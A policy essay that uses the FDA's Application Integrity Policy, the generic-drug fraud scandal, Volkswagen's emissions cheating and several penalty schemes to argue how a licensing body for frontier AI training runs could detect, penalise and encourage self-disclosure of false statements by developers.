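A generic drug is a copy of a brand-name drug, usually one whose patent has run out. In 1984 the Hatch-Waxman Act made generics much easier to license. A generic company no longer had to repeat the original clinical trials and could instead file a shorter application showing that its product was bioequivalent, meaning that it put the same amount of the drug into the blood at about the same rate. The first company to challenge a brand's patent could also get 180 days without competition from other generics.

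Being first was valuable even when nobody disputed a patent. The generic company Mylan, which later sued several rivals over the scandal, argued that the first approved product fills the initial orders and usually keeps a large share of sales after competitors arrive (*Mylan Laboratories, Inc. v. AKZO, NV*, US District Court for the District of Maryland, 1991).

The FDA's rules required it to review applications in order of arrival. Mylan suspected that reviewers were favouring some of its rivals and hired private investigators, who searched an FDA official's rubbish. Mylan took what they found to Congress, and a House subcommittee opened an inquiry in July 1988.

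The FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991) reports that by July 1991, four FDA employees had accepted illegal payments and eleven generic companies had falsified data. A jury convicted the head of the generics division, Marvin Seife, of perjury. The trade publication Pink Sheet reported that the chief executive of American Therapeutics got two years in prison for giving more than $60,000 to four of the division's staff. The court let him visit India before he began his sentence, and he did not return.

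The false data were at least as serious as the bribes. Vitarine and Bolar, which had to show that their versions of a drug matched the original, submitted the original as their own. Two Bolar executives pleaded guilty over the company's version of Dyazide, a blood-pressure drug. In 1982, the laboratory running one of Bolar's tests had caught the company attempting a swap, but the laboratory's president gave it another chance. Other companies rewrote the manufacturing records of their test batches. Halsey Drug's records showed a batch made before its raw materials had arrived, according to Pink Sheet's account of a hearing in December 1990.

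### What triggers the policy

The FDA published the Application Integrity Policy in September 1991. The agency had no power at the time to ban a company from applying, and it presented the policy as an instruction to its managers on how to use reviewers' time. The policy applies when an applicant has engaged in a "pattern or practice" of wrongdoing serious enough to make the agency doubt its data.

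FDA's *Application Integrity Policy*, its 1998 procedures for staff, defines "pattern" and "practice" broadly. A pattern is more than one error or act on a subject that matters to the review, and a practice can be a single act. Omissions count, and so do false statements made by telephone. The agency doesn't have to show intent, because incompetence or careless procedures can also make data unreliable. But before it uses an untrue statement as grounds for applying the policy, it has to decide that the statement was material, and staff should put that decision in writing.

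The policy can cover one application, all those from one factory, or everything the company has filed. Several companies asked the FDA to limit it to applications directly connected with the misconduct. The FDA refused, because when it had found fraud or discrepancies in one of a firm's applications, it had usually gone on to find more in others. Every company that had paid FDA employees also turned out to have filed false data. This evidence comes from companies already under suspicion, so it probably exaggerates how far fraud spreads in a typical firm, but it is still a good reason to check a firm's other applications before trusting them.

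The FDA normally handles problems in a single application through ordinary review. It applies the wider policy if they point to company-wide failings, such as badly trained staff or a lack of procedures for checking data.

### From the letter to the way out

The procedure has six main steps:

1. FDA investigators inspect the company and recommend action.
2. The director of the FDA centre responsible for the product (drugs, biological products or medical devices, for example) signs a letter applying the policy. The company has ten days to say what it will do with each affected application.
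3. Reviewers stop scientific work on those applications, including any that arrive later, while the agency assesses whether the data are valid.
4. The company hires an outside consultant to look for every instance of wrongdoing.
5. The company carries out a corrective action plan, with new procedures, training and an ethics programme. It puts a senior manager in charge and removes anyone who may have been involved from authority over FDA matters.
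6. FDA investigators inspect again. If they are satisfied, the centre director ends the suspension for all the affected applications at once.

During the suspension, the company can't repair a fraudulent application by sending better data. The FDA ordinarily refuses the application, or starts withdrawing its approval if the drug is already on sale. The company then has to file a new application that identifies the false parts of the old one, and its chief executive must certify it. Starting over is a severe penalty in a business where being first matters. Companies objected that no executive could know all the data personally. The FDA answered that the signer is responsible for having procedures that make the data reliable. Congress later took a similar approach in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

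The consultant sends its reports to the FDA and the company at the same time, so managers can't soften them first. The FDA still treats the outside audit only as an addition to its own. American Therapeutics had hired a consultant to review its applications, and when the FDA checked the first four reviews, it found false information or discrepancies in all four that the consultant had missed.

Paul Vogel, who ran the FDA's compliance work on generics, told Congress that an audit of falsified records risks "confirming that false records corroborate each other". He encouraged another company, Par, to interview its staff as well, but some people named in the records wouldn't discuss them, and about 40 employees of Par and its subsidiary had hired criminal lawyers. An AI auditor could also find false records that corroborate each other, since Company X's altered access logs would match the seventeen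 tests in its application.

### Debarment

Congress gave the FDA the power to exclude applicants in the Generic Drug Enforcement Act of May 1992. By then prosecutors had obtained 26 guilty pleas and convictions, according to *FDA's Faulty Safeguards Against Corruption* (2008), a report by the Republican staff of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

The FDA must debar companies and people convicted of certain federal felonies. A company convicted over a generic application cannot submit such applications for one to ten years, or ever again if it has to be debarred a second time within a decade. A person convicted over the development or approval of any drug can never again work "in any capacity" for a company with a drug application. The FDA may also impose shorter bans for lesser offences, and on a senior manager who has no conviction but knew of the crime, knew it was illegal, and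 did nothing.

By February 2008 the FDA had debarred 71 people, 32 of them over the original scandal, but no companies. It took the agency more than 38 months on average to start debarment proceedings after a conviction. The committee's staff blamed this on the FDA's lack of central responsibility and written guidance. They also noted that the law did not let the FDA debar a brand-name company that falsified data for a new drug.

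A lifetime ban hurts a young scientist far more than an owner who has already sold the business. According to the House subcommittee's figures in Pink Sheet, K. C. Bae, the owner of MY-K Laboratories, left with $20 million and received three months in prison and a $25,000 fine. The FDA later debarred him for life, and he lost his appeal in *Bae v. Shalala*.

The law lets the FDA shorten a ban for someone who helps prosecutors. Pink Sheet's *Former Generic Industry Exec Who Went Undercover For DOJ No Longer Debarred* describes an executive debarred in 1993 who eventually had his ban shortened, although the FDA's enforcement office opposed his petition.

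### How long companies stay on the list

The FDA publishes the names of companies under the policy in its *Application Integrity Policy List*. In August 2026, the list contained eleven firms, five of them marked as out of business. Its revision history shows how long some recent cases lasted.

| Company | Added | Removed | Time on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic Products | March 2004 | September 2005 | 1 year 6 months |
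| Plus Orthopedics | April 2004 | September 2007 | 3 years 5 months |
| Applied Biotech | March 2005 | July 2010 | 5 years 4 months |
| Hill Dermaceuticals | October 2011 | December 2021 | 10 years 2 months |
| Ranbaxy (one site in India) | February 2009 | Still listed in August 2026 | 17 years 6 months |

These times show that a suspension can outlast the commercial life of the product it affects. They don't measure how quickly the FDA works, because a company may spend years on its corrective plan or lose interest in the American market.

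Hill was also the last company the FDA added to the list. The agency has not added even AveXis, a gene-therapy company that disclosed manipulated data only after the FDA approved its product in 2019.

### Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy, a large Indian maker of generics, is the most important case since the original scandal. The chronology in FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* begins in 2002. The agency sent a warning letter about the company's Paonta Sahib site in 2006 and restricted imports from that site and another in September 2008. In February 2009 it applied the Application Integrity Policy to Paonta Sahib because of falsified data.

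The FDA limited its action against Ranbaxy to drugs and applications that relied on data from the company's Paonta Sahib site. *FDA Takes Regulatory Action against Ranbaxy India Plant* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2009) lists three affected groups: approved drugs made at the site for the American market, pending applications, and certain drugs made in the United States. Ranbaxy could withdraw each affected application or let the agency assess it. In November 2011 the FDA approved the company's generic version of Lipitor, the best-selling cholesterol drug, while its action against the site was still in force.

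A court-approved settlement in January 2012 went further, requiring Ranbaxy to withdraw every application containing data from Batamandi, a plant at Paonta Sahib, and barring it from ever applying again for the drugs concerned, as RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported. The FDA removed 27 applications, according to PharmAsia News' *U.S. FDA Removes 27 Ranbaxy Generic Applications As Part Of Decree*. In 2013 the company pleaded guilty to charges that included false statements to the FDA.

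In 2013 and 2014 the agency also stopped two other Ranbaxy plants, Mohali and Toansa, from supplying the American market. Sun Pharma bought the company soon afterwards, and in May 2023 the FDA was still writing to it about violations at Mohali. The later problems may have had separate causes, but they suggest that the FDA was too optimistic in limiting its doubts to one site. A licensing body could suspend applications that depend on the suspect data and immediately inspect a sample of the rest.

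### Inspections and contract laboratories

The FDA still finds falsified data. Pink Sheet's *Top FDA Compliance Official Notes 'Revival' Of Data Integrity Fraud* reports a talk by Thomas Cosgrove, who oversaw manufacturing quality in the FDA's drug centre. Of the 26 warning letters that makers of drug ingredients received in 2016, 16 involved data integrity. Inspectors found companies that repeated tests until they passed, selected favourable results, reused old data, or switched off the software that records changes.

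Cosgrove said the agency now relied more on its inspectors' written findings. In his view, findings serious enough that the FDA decides it must act have the same effect as applying the Application Integrity Policy did 15 or 20 years earlier. This approach is simpler because the FDA can act on what inspectors saw at one site without first judging the whole company, but it does not automatically lead to a review of the company's other filings.

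Inspections also work better when the false data come from a contractor. Drug companies often pay outside laboratories to run their comparison tests, and one laboratory may serve dozens of clients. In 2016 the FDA found that Semler, a laboratory in India, had substituted samples and data from one group of patients for another's, and Semler's clients had to repeat their studies. Clients of two other Indian laboratories, Panexcell and Synchron, also had to repeat theirs in 2021, as did clients of a fourth, Synapse, in 2024.

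Suspending every application from each client would have punished companies that may not have known about the false data. The 1991 policy already accounts for this by having the FDA consider, when deciding how far to extend its doubts, whether the applicant knew or should have known that the data were false and whether the same source supplied other applications.

### Patients and innocent staff

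Gibbs (2005), a lawyer who advised device companies, argues against the policy in *What You Don't Know about AIP Can Hurt You*. He says Congress let the FDA reject an application containing false information but never said it could stop reviewing a company's other applications. The company usually gets no warning and no hearing. A few dishonest or incompetent employees can stop the whole firm's approvals for a year or more, leaving their colleagues' work unreviewed and patients waiting for new devices.

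FDA had answered part of this in 1991, when it said that a delay in reviewing data is not a sanction and that a company keeps its procedural rights if the agency later refuses or withdraws an approval. That distinction matters little to a company that can't sell anything new for a year. The answer on patients is stronger, because reviewers may continue reviewing drugs that promise an important advance, are medically necessary, or have only one supplier. Patients also lose less when a suspension affects a generic, because the brand-name drug remains on sale, though usually at a higher price.

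Gibbs wants the FDA to give a company notice before it acts and thinks a week's delay would do no harm, but a guilty company could destroy a good deal of evidence in that time. A licensing body could avoid this by copying the company's logs and test records before giving it a week to reply. Gibbs also wants the FDA to end a suspension once the outside auditor and the corrective plan are satisfactory, without waiting for another inspection. The American Therapeutics audits are a strong argument for waiting. A deadline for the inspection would be better, and Gibbs notes that the FDA's local offices already had a 60-day target for device companies.

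The harm to innocent employees is still the hardest part of the objection to answer. A narrower suspension protects some of them, but people who work on the suspect applications will lose time and perhaps their jobs because of something a colleague did. The alternative is to let reviewers rely on data that may be false, which puts the public at risk instead.

### Which of Company X's licences come into doubt

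Suppose Company X is halfway through a licensed run of 1.3 × 10^26 operations. It has also applied for a larger run, and its previous model is on sale. An inspector then proves that the application for the current run left out the three bad biological-weapons tests.

The FDA can often wait for a pattern to appear across many filings, but the licensing body would have too few filings to do so. One generic company, Chelsea, had 200 applications to audit, while a frontier developer might file one or two a year. A single deliberate falsehood about a material fact should be enough to start the procedure, as should several careless ones.

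How far the doubt spreads should depend on where the falsehood came from:

| Source of the falsehood | What the licensing body should re-examine |
|---|---|
| One testing team | Every application that uses the team's results, including those for earlier models |
| The company's compute records | All its compute totals, including runs it reported as below the threshold |
| An outside testing laboratory | Every application, from any developer, that relies on the laboratory |
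| A senior signer who knew | Everything the company filed while that person was signing |

In Company X's case, review of the larger run should stop, because its forecast would depend on the same team's tests. The current run should pause the next time the company saves the weights. It can resume from there later, so the company loses time but not the work already done.

If a 90-day delay costs Company X about $500 million in sales, a year's suspension would cost it about $2 billion. The licensing body therefore needs its own deadlines for each step, and someone outside the team that found the falsehood should approve the suspension.

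The FDA lets companies under the policy make protective changes to the labels of approved drugs, and an AI developer should likewise be able to repair security flaws and strengthen safeguards in models already in use. An exception for "critically needed" products, like the FDA's, would be much riskier for AI because nearly every developer would claim that its next model was essential to medicine or national security.

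### A model that already exists

The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval and seek a recall. But a developer that loses its licence after training a model still has the weights, and can copy them, train them further, or use them to teach another model. Withdrawing the licence would achieve little if Company X could continue using the model internally.

The licensing body should therefore be able to order the company to lock the weights under an inspector's supervision. The order should bar deployment, further training, internal use, and the production of training data for other models. The body would then have the model retested, and the new tests would include the biological ones the company hid. Company X could not keep its licence by sending in the missing results. It would have to file a new application that identifies what was false in the old one, with a certificate from its chief executive.

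If the new tests showed that the model was no more dangerous than the original application claimed, the body could license it. Deleting the model should be a last resort, partly because it would destroy evidence.

A model already on sale is harder to deal with, because hospitals and other businesses may depend on it. When Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026, every user lost access. Unless the hidden results show an immediate danger, the licensing body could close the model to new customers and give existing ones a few weeks to move. Nobody can recall published weights, so the body should resolve any doubt about an application before it allows publication.

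### Who audits

The licensing body will probably need outside auditors. Even the FDA had limited resources, which was part of the reason it recommended them. But few people are qualified to audit a frontier developer, and many of them work for developers or hope to. If the licensing body shared the FDA's preference for auditors with no past or present link to the applicant, it might have almost nobody to choose from.

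The body could ease this by choosing and paying the auditor itself, then billing the applicant. An organisation that had assessed Company X under something like the FRONTIER Act should not get the job, because it would be checking its own work. The auditor should interview staff as well as read logs, and compare the logs with the chip and cloud records described earlier.

The licensing body should also compare the digital fingerprints of the two sets of weights to check that the testers examined the model the company intended to deploy. Otherwise a developer could do what Vitarine and Bolar did and have a safer product tested in place of its own. As at the FDA, the licensing body would then repeat part of the audit before accepting it.

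### Debarring people and companies

Company X should keep anyone who may have been involved from testing models or preparing applications until the audit is over. They needn't be dismissed, and the FDA says the same of drug companies' staff.

Frontier AI developers would be harder to debar than generic drug makers, because there are so few frontier developers. If Company X supplied the government or much of the economy, officials would be reluctant to exclude it for ten years, and the company would know that. A suspension that ends when the company meets published conditions is a more believable threat.

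Debarment of individuals should be narrower and faster than under the 1992 law. Someone who knowingly falsified test results could lose the right to sign or supply evidence for any developer's application but still work in AI. The licensing body should be able to impose this after a hearing, without waiting for a criminal conviction. The FDA's debarments began an average of 38 months after conviction, and in that time a dishonest head of testing could prepare the applications for several more models.

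## Setting fines and revocation so that misstatement does not pay

A suspension like the FDA's protects reviewers from bad data, but it starts only after someone finds a false statement. The threat of fines and revocation is meant to work earlier, when Company X is deciding what to write. It deters a misstatement only if the company expects to lose more from it than it gains.

Under the formula in Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), an offence pays when the gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty. Company X would gain $500 million from a misstatement and has a 20% chance of being caught. For the misstatement not to pay, the penalty has to exceed $500 million ÷ 0.2, or $2.5 billion, which is about 4% of the company's annual turnover.

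The calculation treats the company as a single decision-maker that cares only about the average outcome, but a manager who slants a forecast may collect a bonus now and leave before any fine arrives. It also assumes that the company keeps its gain when caught. If the company had to hand the gain back as well, a fine of $2 billion would be enough. Delay raises the required fine. For a company that discounts future money at 10% a year, a fine that arrives three years after the misstatement must be about $3.3 billion to deter as much as an immediate fine of $2.5 billion. The penalty used in the formula must also be the one the authority will actually impose, which is usually well below the legal maximum.

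### The maximum penalties in current laws and bills

No existing law penalises a false application for a training licence, so the best available test is what each law's maximum penalty would cost Company X if that law applied.

Amendments to California's SB 53 cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). They also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Regulators find out about false statements through audits and tips, so the amendments reduced the probability of detection as well as the penalty. As enacted, California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps the penalty at $1 million per violation and lets only the Attorney General sue. Company X's expected penalty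 would be $0.2 million, compared with $2 million under the original cap, so the cut made little practical difference to a company of this size.

New York made a similar cut to its maximum fines. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* records a tenfold reduction, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the stakes "modest" and reported that the governor had pressed for lower penalties. Both limits remain in the current text (New York State Senate, *Violations*, 2026). Illinois chose the same two figures in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Like New York's law, SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its duties begin only in 2028.

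Under New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a developer that fails to correct false information about its names, offices and owners faces a separate charge of $1,000 a day. The version of SB 315 that the Illinois General Assembly published after the first chamber's vote has the same amount, and the FRONTIER Act would charge $10,000 a day for a similar offence. These sums are trivial for Company X, but a charge that grows until the company corrects its filing is a better design than a flat cap. The daily rate would have to be about $14 million to reach $2.5 billion over 180 days.

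The FRONTIER Act also has a larger daily penalty. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer that breaks the reporting rules, including the ban on knowingly false statements, owes up to $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. If Company X's false statement stood for 180 days, the maximum would be $180 million and the expected penalty $36 million. These figures hold only if a court treats a false sentence in a published report as a new violation every day until someone corrects it. The company would argue that it made the statement once and owes $1 million.

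In the EU, penalties rise with the size of the company. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This limit also applies to incomplete or misleading replies to its formal requests. For Company X, 3% is $1.8 billion, which makes the expected penalty $360 million. A different article covers misleading replies to national authorities and to the private bodies that certify high-risk systems. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII* gives its limit as €7.5 million or, for companies, 1% of turnover. As a share of turnover, a licensing law modelled on the AI Act would therefore set the maximum fine for misleading the Commission three times as high as for telling the same lie to a national authority or certifier.

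| Law or bill | Maximum for Company X | Expected penalty at 20% detection | Detection needed to outweigh $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $0.2 million | Impossible |
| RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million | $0.2 million, then $0.6 million | Impossible |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | $180 million after 180 days | $36 million | Impossible |
| EU AI Act, replies to national authorities | $600 million | $120 million | 83% |
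| EU AI Act, replies to the Commission | $1.8 billion | $360 million | 28% |

Even the last row overstates the threat, because the European Commission rarely imposes fines near the maximum. In merger control, it can fine a company up to 1% of turnover for giving incorrect information. In 2019 the Commission fined General Electric €52 million, less than 0.1% of GE's turnover, for saying that the company had no offshore wind turbine above 6 megawatts in development while it was offering customers a 12-megawatt one.

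The law can instead tie the cap to the gain. California's *Financial Code section 5310* limits a civil penalty to $1 million but lets it rise to the amount the violator gained or others lost. SB 53 has no such clause. US criminal law lets a court fine an offender up to twice the gain, which would mean up to $1 billion for Company X if prosecutors convicted it of lying to a federal agency. If the chance of detection is 20%, the fine has to be five times the gain, so neither cap is high enough. A licensing law could set the maximum at the higher of five times the gain and 5% of turnover. The turnover option matters because the gain from a false forecast would be hard to prove in court.

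Large fines work less well against small developers. A company with $500 million in turnover would go bankrupt long before it had paid a $2.5 billion fine, so beyond a certain point a larger fine adds no deterrence. The personal penalties described earlier, such as losing a bonus or the right to sign, are more useful against such companies.

This arithmetic does not cover the Sanders-Casar bill, whose "corporate death penalty" would, as MeriTalk explains the term, force a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. If Company X were worth $600 billion, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of dissolution would cost it more on average than the lie could earn. However, Sanders and Casar's summary applies the penalty to attempts to violate or circumvent the bill's pauses and prohibitions, and it lists no separate penalty for false statements. The full text was not public when they announced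 the bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A lie that got a banned model past review would presumably count as circumvention, but an understated forecast for a model that the agency would have approved anyway might not.

### Better detection or larger fines

The evidence mostly weighs against inspecting rarely and imposing enormous fines, though this is the cheapest policy under Becker's formula. In that formula, a 20% chance of a $2.5 billion fine deters exactly as well as a 50% chance of a $1 billion fine, so a regulator can save money on inspectors by raising the fine.

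Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more than the severity of the punishment. Most of the research it covers concerns theft and violence, and executives with lawyers may weigh the risks more carefully than people who commit those crimes. A 2014 review of studies of corporate crime by Sally Simpson and colleagues is closer to the licensing case. It found little sign that punishment alone deterred companies, and more consistent effects where agencies combined inspections, education and penalties. The studies it reviewed varied in quality.

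Fines still matter. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills and found that one additional fine in a state cut violations there by about two-thirds in the following year. Most of the improvement came from mills that had not been fined but had learned that the regulator was serious. Warnings without fines had no measurable effect. The fines were small for the companies involved, which suggests that managers were responding to the news that the regulator was checking.

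For Company X, raising the chance of detection from 20% to 50% lowers the necessary fine from $2.5 billion to $1 billion, which is below the EU's 3% cap. But the chance of detection varies by type of statement, so a fine based on one average rate would be too high for some and too low for others. A licensing body with sales records and cloud invoices might catch an understated chip count 80% of the time, and a fine of $625 million would deter that. It might catch a hidden test result only 10% of the time, which would require a fine of $5 billion. The licensing body should therefore spend most of its detection budget on statements that leave few traces, using interviews and rewards for whistleblowers.

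### Volkswagen

Before Volkswagen could sell its diesel engines in the United States, they had to pass an emissions test, and it had to describe any device that changed how the emission controls worked. Starting with the 2009 models, its engineers installed software that recognised the test and turned the controls up. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, including about 590,000 in the US.

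American law already allowed regulators to fine Volkswagen up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the 482,000 cars in the first official notice. If the company expected to pay that much when caught, even a gain of $1 billion would have justified the risk only if the chance of being caught was below about 6%. An estimate that low may have been reasonable until 2014, because regulators tested the cars in laboratories, where the cheating software worked.

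Researchers at West Virginia University then drove some of the cars with measuring equipment in the boot, on a grant of well under $100,000 from a non-profit group. When California's air regulator asked about the results, Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical faults and offered a software update. It admitted the cheating in September 2015, before anyone had imposed a fine, because regulators had made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesels without an explanation.

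In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three crimes and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, most of it for buying back cars and compensating their owners. The total cost worldwide passed €30 billion. A US court sentenced the engineer James Liang to 40 months in prison and Oliver Schmidt, who had run the company's environmental office in Michigan, to seven years. The former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, also faces US charges, but Germany doesn't extradite its citizens to the United States. His trial in Germany opened in 2024 and stopped because of his health. In 2025 a German court convicted four former managers and engineers and sentenced two to prison.

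German prosecutors also showed how to get around a low cap on fines. In 2018 they ordered Volkswagen to pay €1 billion, although the maximum fine for the offence was €5 million. The other €995 million was the economic benefit the company had gained from the cars.

It's hard to say whether the Volkswagen case made other companies more honest, since nobody can count the cheating it prevented, but the record is at least mixed. In December 2023 the engine maker Cummins agreed to pay $1.675 billion over pickup truck engines that, according to the US government, had defeat devices or undisclosed emission controls. Some were 2023 models, made years after the Volkswagen convictions. Cummins admitted no wrongdoing. Regulators changed their tests as well as their fines. From 2017 the EU required road tests for new car models, which made software like Volkswagen's much less useful.

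### Revoking a licence

The regulators' threat to Volkswagen worked because every model year needed a new certificate. Nuclear licences last for decades, so the law has to allow regulators to withdraw them. Section 186 of the US Atomic Energy Act lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission revoke a licence for "any material false statement" in the application. The Commission does not have to show that it would have refused the licence if it had known the truth.

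The European Commission has a narrower power over mergers. It may revoke a clearance if the decision was based on incorrect information for which one of the companies is responsible, or if a company obtained it by deceit. Because of the words "based on", a lie that didn't affect the outcome leaves the clearance intact, as it did for Facebook and WhatsApp. In 1999 the Commission withdrew its approval of a merger between the French drug makers Sanofi and Synthélabo, which had not disclosed an overlap between their businesses, and approved the deal again after they offered a remedy. For a training licence, the nuclear wording is better, because a licensing body would struggle to prove what it would have decided about a model that now exists.

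Regulators seldom revoke the licences of important companies. The NRC fined the owner of Davis-Besse $5.45 million over the damaged reactor lid, but the plant kept its licence and returned to service in 2004. North Anna, where the owner failed to report a geological fault, still generates power. Similar reluctance appears in other fields. In 2009, Pfizer settled a case over its illegal marketing of the painkiller Bextra. Convicting the parent company would probably have barred it from selling to the US government's health programmes, cutting off patients who used its other drugs, so a subsidiary pleaded guilty instead.

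Company X could expect similar treatment if hospitals, banks or the armed forces ran on its models. Governments do act against leading developers. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 are an example, but the Commerce Department lifted them after 18 days. A company that expects the government to give in will give little weight to the threat of revocation. If it puts the chance of revocation at one in a hundred, the threat adds little to the deterrent effect of a fine.

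If the public depends on a plant whose licence the NRC has revoked, section 188 of the Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC take possession and have the plant operated, paying the owner fair compensation. AI bills have not copied this provision. A licensing body could likewise appoint an outside manager to keep an existing model running for critical customers, while the company lost control of it and any profit from it. Running a frontier model takes specialised staff and data centres, so this would be practical only if the company's own employees kept working.

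Threats of smaller sanctions are more credible. Refusing Company X's next application for a year would cost it about $2 billion in delayed sales, on the earlier assumption about delay, without affecting its current customers. Adding the EU's maximum fine of $1.8 billion brings the total to $3.8 billion. At 20% detection, the expected penalty is $760 million, so the misstatement would no longer pay. Halving the fine would lower the expected penalty to $580 million, and the misstatement would still not pay. It would pay again if the refusal period were also cut to six months.

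### Whether anyone can take back a trained model

When the NRC revokes a licence, it can also repossess the nuclear material, which is physical and exists in one place. A licensing body that seizes a developer's weights can't be sure it has every copy, because the company or a thief may have copied them before the order arrived. Even if the company deletes every copy, it keeps what its researchers learned, which may be worth a large part of the training budget.

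US regulators have nevertheless ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 a Federal Trade Commission settlement required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to destroy the facial-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. But Everalbum was a small company with one product and had little reason to keep a secret copy. Company X would have spent heavily on its model and could profit from a hidden copy without any customer noticing.

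The FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders has the most careful wording on copies so far. An order suspending a model also covers versions made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging it, and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. It binds affiliates and successors, and each day of violation can cost $10 million. Over 180 days that is $1.8 billion, the same as the EU's maximum for Company X. However, the order automatically covers models trained on the outputs only if they are developed after the company receives it, so officials would have to find and name any that already existed.

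A false application would not be a ground for one of these orders, though. The Secretary of Commerce must find an imminent catastrophic risk, and a final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. A licensing law could borrow the language on copies and attach it to revocation, but this would still depend on finding the copies. A licensing body should therefore treat revocation mainly as a way to remove the profit from a model and assume that the capability may survive.

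### Whether heavy penalties make companies defensive

Some scholars of regulation think large penalties can make an industry less honest. Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan argued in *Going by the Book* (1982) that inspectors who punish every violation teach companies to do the legal minimum, contest every finding and tell officials nothing that the law doesn't require. This would harm an AI licensing body more than most agencies, because the companies it regulates understand the technology better than it does.

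In 1994, the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen pointed out that a company that searches for wrongdoing among its own staff creates evidence that the authorities may find. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a team at Company X has lied in an application without the managers' knowledge, and that an internal audit would raise the chance of the licensing body discovering the lie from 20% to 50%. With a $2.5 billion fine, ordering the audit adds $75 million to the company's expected penalty. A larger fine therefore gives the company a stronger incentive not to audit. A compulsory audit before signing removes part of this incentive, and a lower penalty for companies that report what they find could remove most of the rest.

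Large fines also frighten honest applicants if the authority makes mistakes. With a penalty of $2.5 billion, an applicant with a 1% chance of a wrongful finding would face an expected penalty of $25 million per application and would spend heavily on lawyers to avoid it. The full penalty should therefore require proof that somebody knew the statement was false. Careless errors of fact could carry a modest fine, and a forecast made after proper inquiry should carry none.

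*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, proposes a way to combine the two approaches. A regulator starts with persuasion, moves up through warnings, fines and suspension to revocation only if the company keeps resisting, and comes back down when it cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite thought the mild steps would work best when the company knew the severe ones were available. That seems right for late corrections and incomplete answers, which Company X's reviewers would see often enough to build a working relationship.

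A gradual response is poorly suited to a deliberate lie about a dangerous capability. It needs several rounds, but a developer files few applications and has a finished model at the end of each. If the first knowing misstatement earned only a warning, Company X could make one without penalty. The licensing body would have to start near the top of the scale for such lies, imposing the fine and the year's suspension together, and escalate gradually only in other cases.

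## Rewarding applicants who correct their own false statements

Suppose a manager at Company X discovers, two months into the licensed run, that the application left out the three bad biological-weapons tests. If the company keeps quiet, it has an 80% chance of never being found out. If it confesses and the licensing body imposes the full penalty, it turns a 20% risk of that penalty into a certainty. A heavier penalty deters lying before filing, but afterwards it gives the company a stronger reason to hide the lie, and perhaps to alter the access logs. Self-disclosure, which means reporting one's own false statement before the authority finds it, therefore has to leave the company better off than silence would.

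### How much a confession should cost

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how much to reduce the fine for self-reporting. A company that has already filed a false statement expects to lose pF if it stays silent, where F is the full fine and p is the chance of being caught. If it reports, it pays a reduced fine r, so it reports when r is below pF. If r is only slightly below pF, a company deciding whether to lie expects to lose almost as much as it would if there were no reduced fine.

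With the EU's maximum fine of $1.8 billion and a 20% chance of being caught, Company X expects to lose $360 million by staying silent. If confessing costs $359 million, the company does better to confess, and the expected cost of lying falls by only $1 million.

Kaplow and Shavell identify two advantages of self-reporting. The authority doesn't have to spend money detecting people who report themselves, and those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. Licensing adds a third advantage, because the reviewer learns about the bad tests while the training run can still be paused.

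Self-reporting doesn't strengthen a weak penalty, though. Company X gains $500 million from the misstatement, so it would still be $141 million ahead after confessing. The right payment also depends on what the company lied about, because some lies are easier to detect than others. The table uses the rough detection rates assumed earlier.

| False statement | Chance of being caught | Expected loss from silence | Result if every confession costs $359 million |
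|---|---|---|---|
| Understated chip count | 80% | $1.44 billion | Company X can lie, confess and keep $141 million |
| Average misstatement | 20% | $360 million | Company X confesses |
| Hidden test result | 10% | $180 million | Company X stays silent |

A uniform discount is therefore risky because it makes the chip lie profitable when it otherwise would not have been worth telling. Regulators need to offer only a little leniency for correcting facts that inspectors can easily check, but much more for revealing hidden test results.

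The payment also has to include everything else a confession would cost the company. A year's suspension would cost Company X about $2 billion, so it would not confess to save part of a fine if confessing led to the suspension. Shareholders might also sue, and prosecutors might bring charges for lying to a federal agency. A licensing body's offer of leniency is worth much less than it seems unless prosecutors have agreed to it.

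### Four American schemes

Existing schemes differ in their deadlines and in whether the company keeps its profit. The schemes covered below are the Justice Department's antitrust leniency policy, the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Audit Policy of 2000, the Commerce Department's export-control rules, revised in 2024, and the general corporate policy of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, revised in May 2025.

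| Scheme | Who qualifies | By when | What the company hands over | What the authority forgives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust leniency | The first cartel member to report | Promptly after discovery, in some cases even after an investigation has begun | A full account and continuing cooperation | Criminal charges against the company and usually its cooperating staff |
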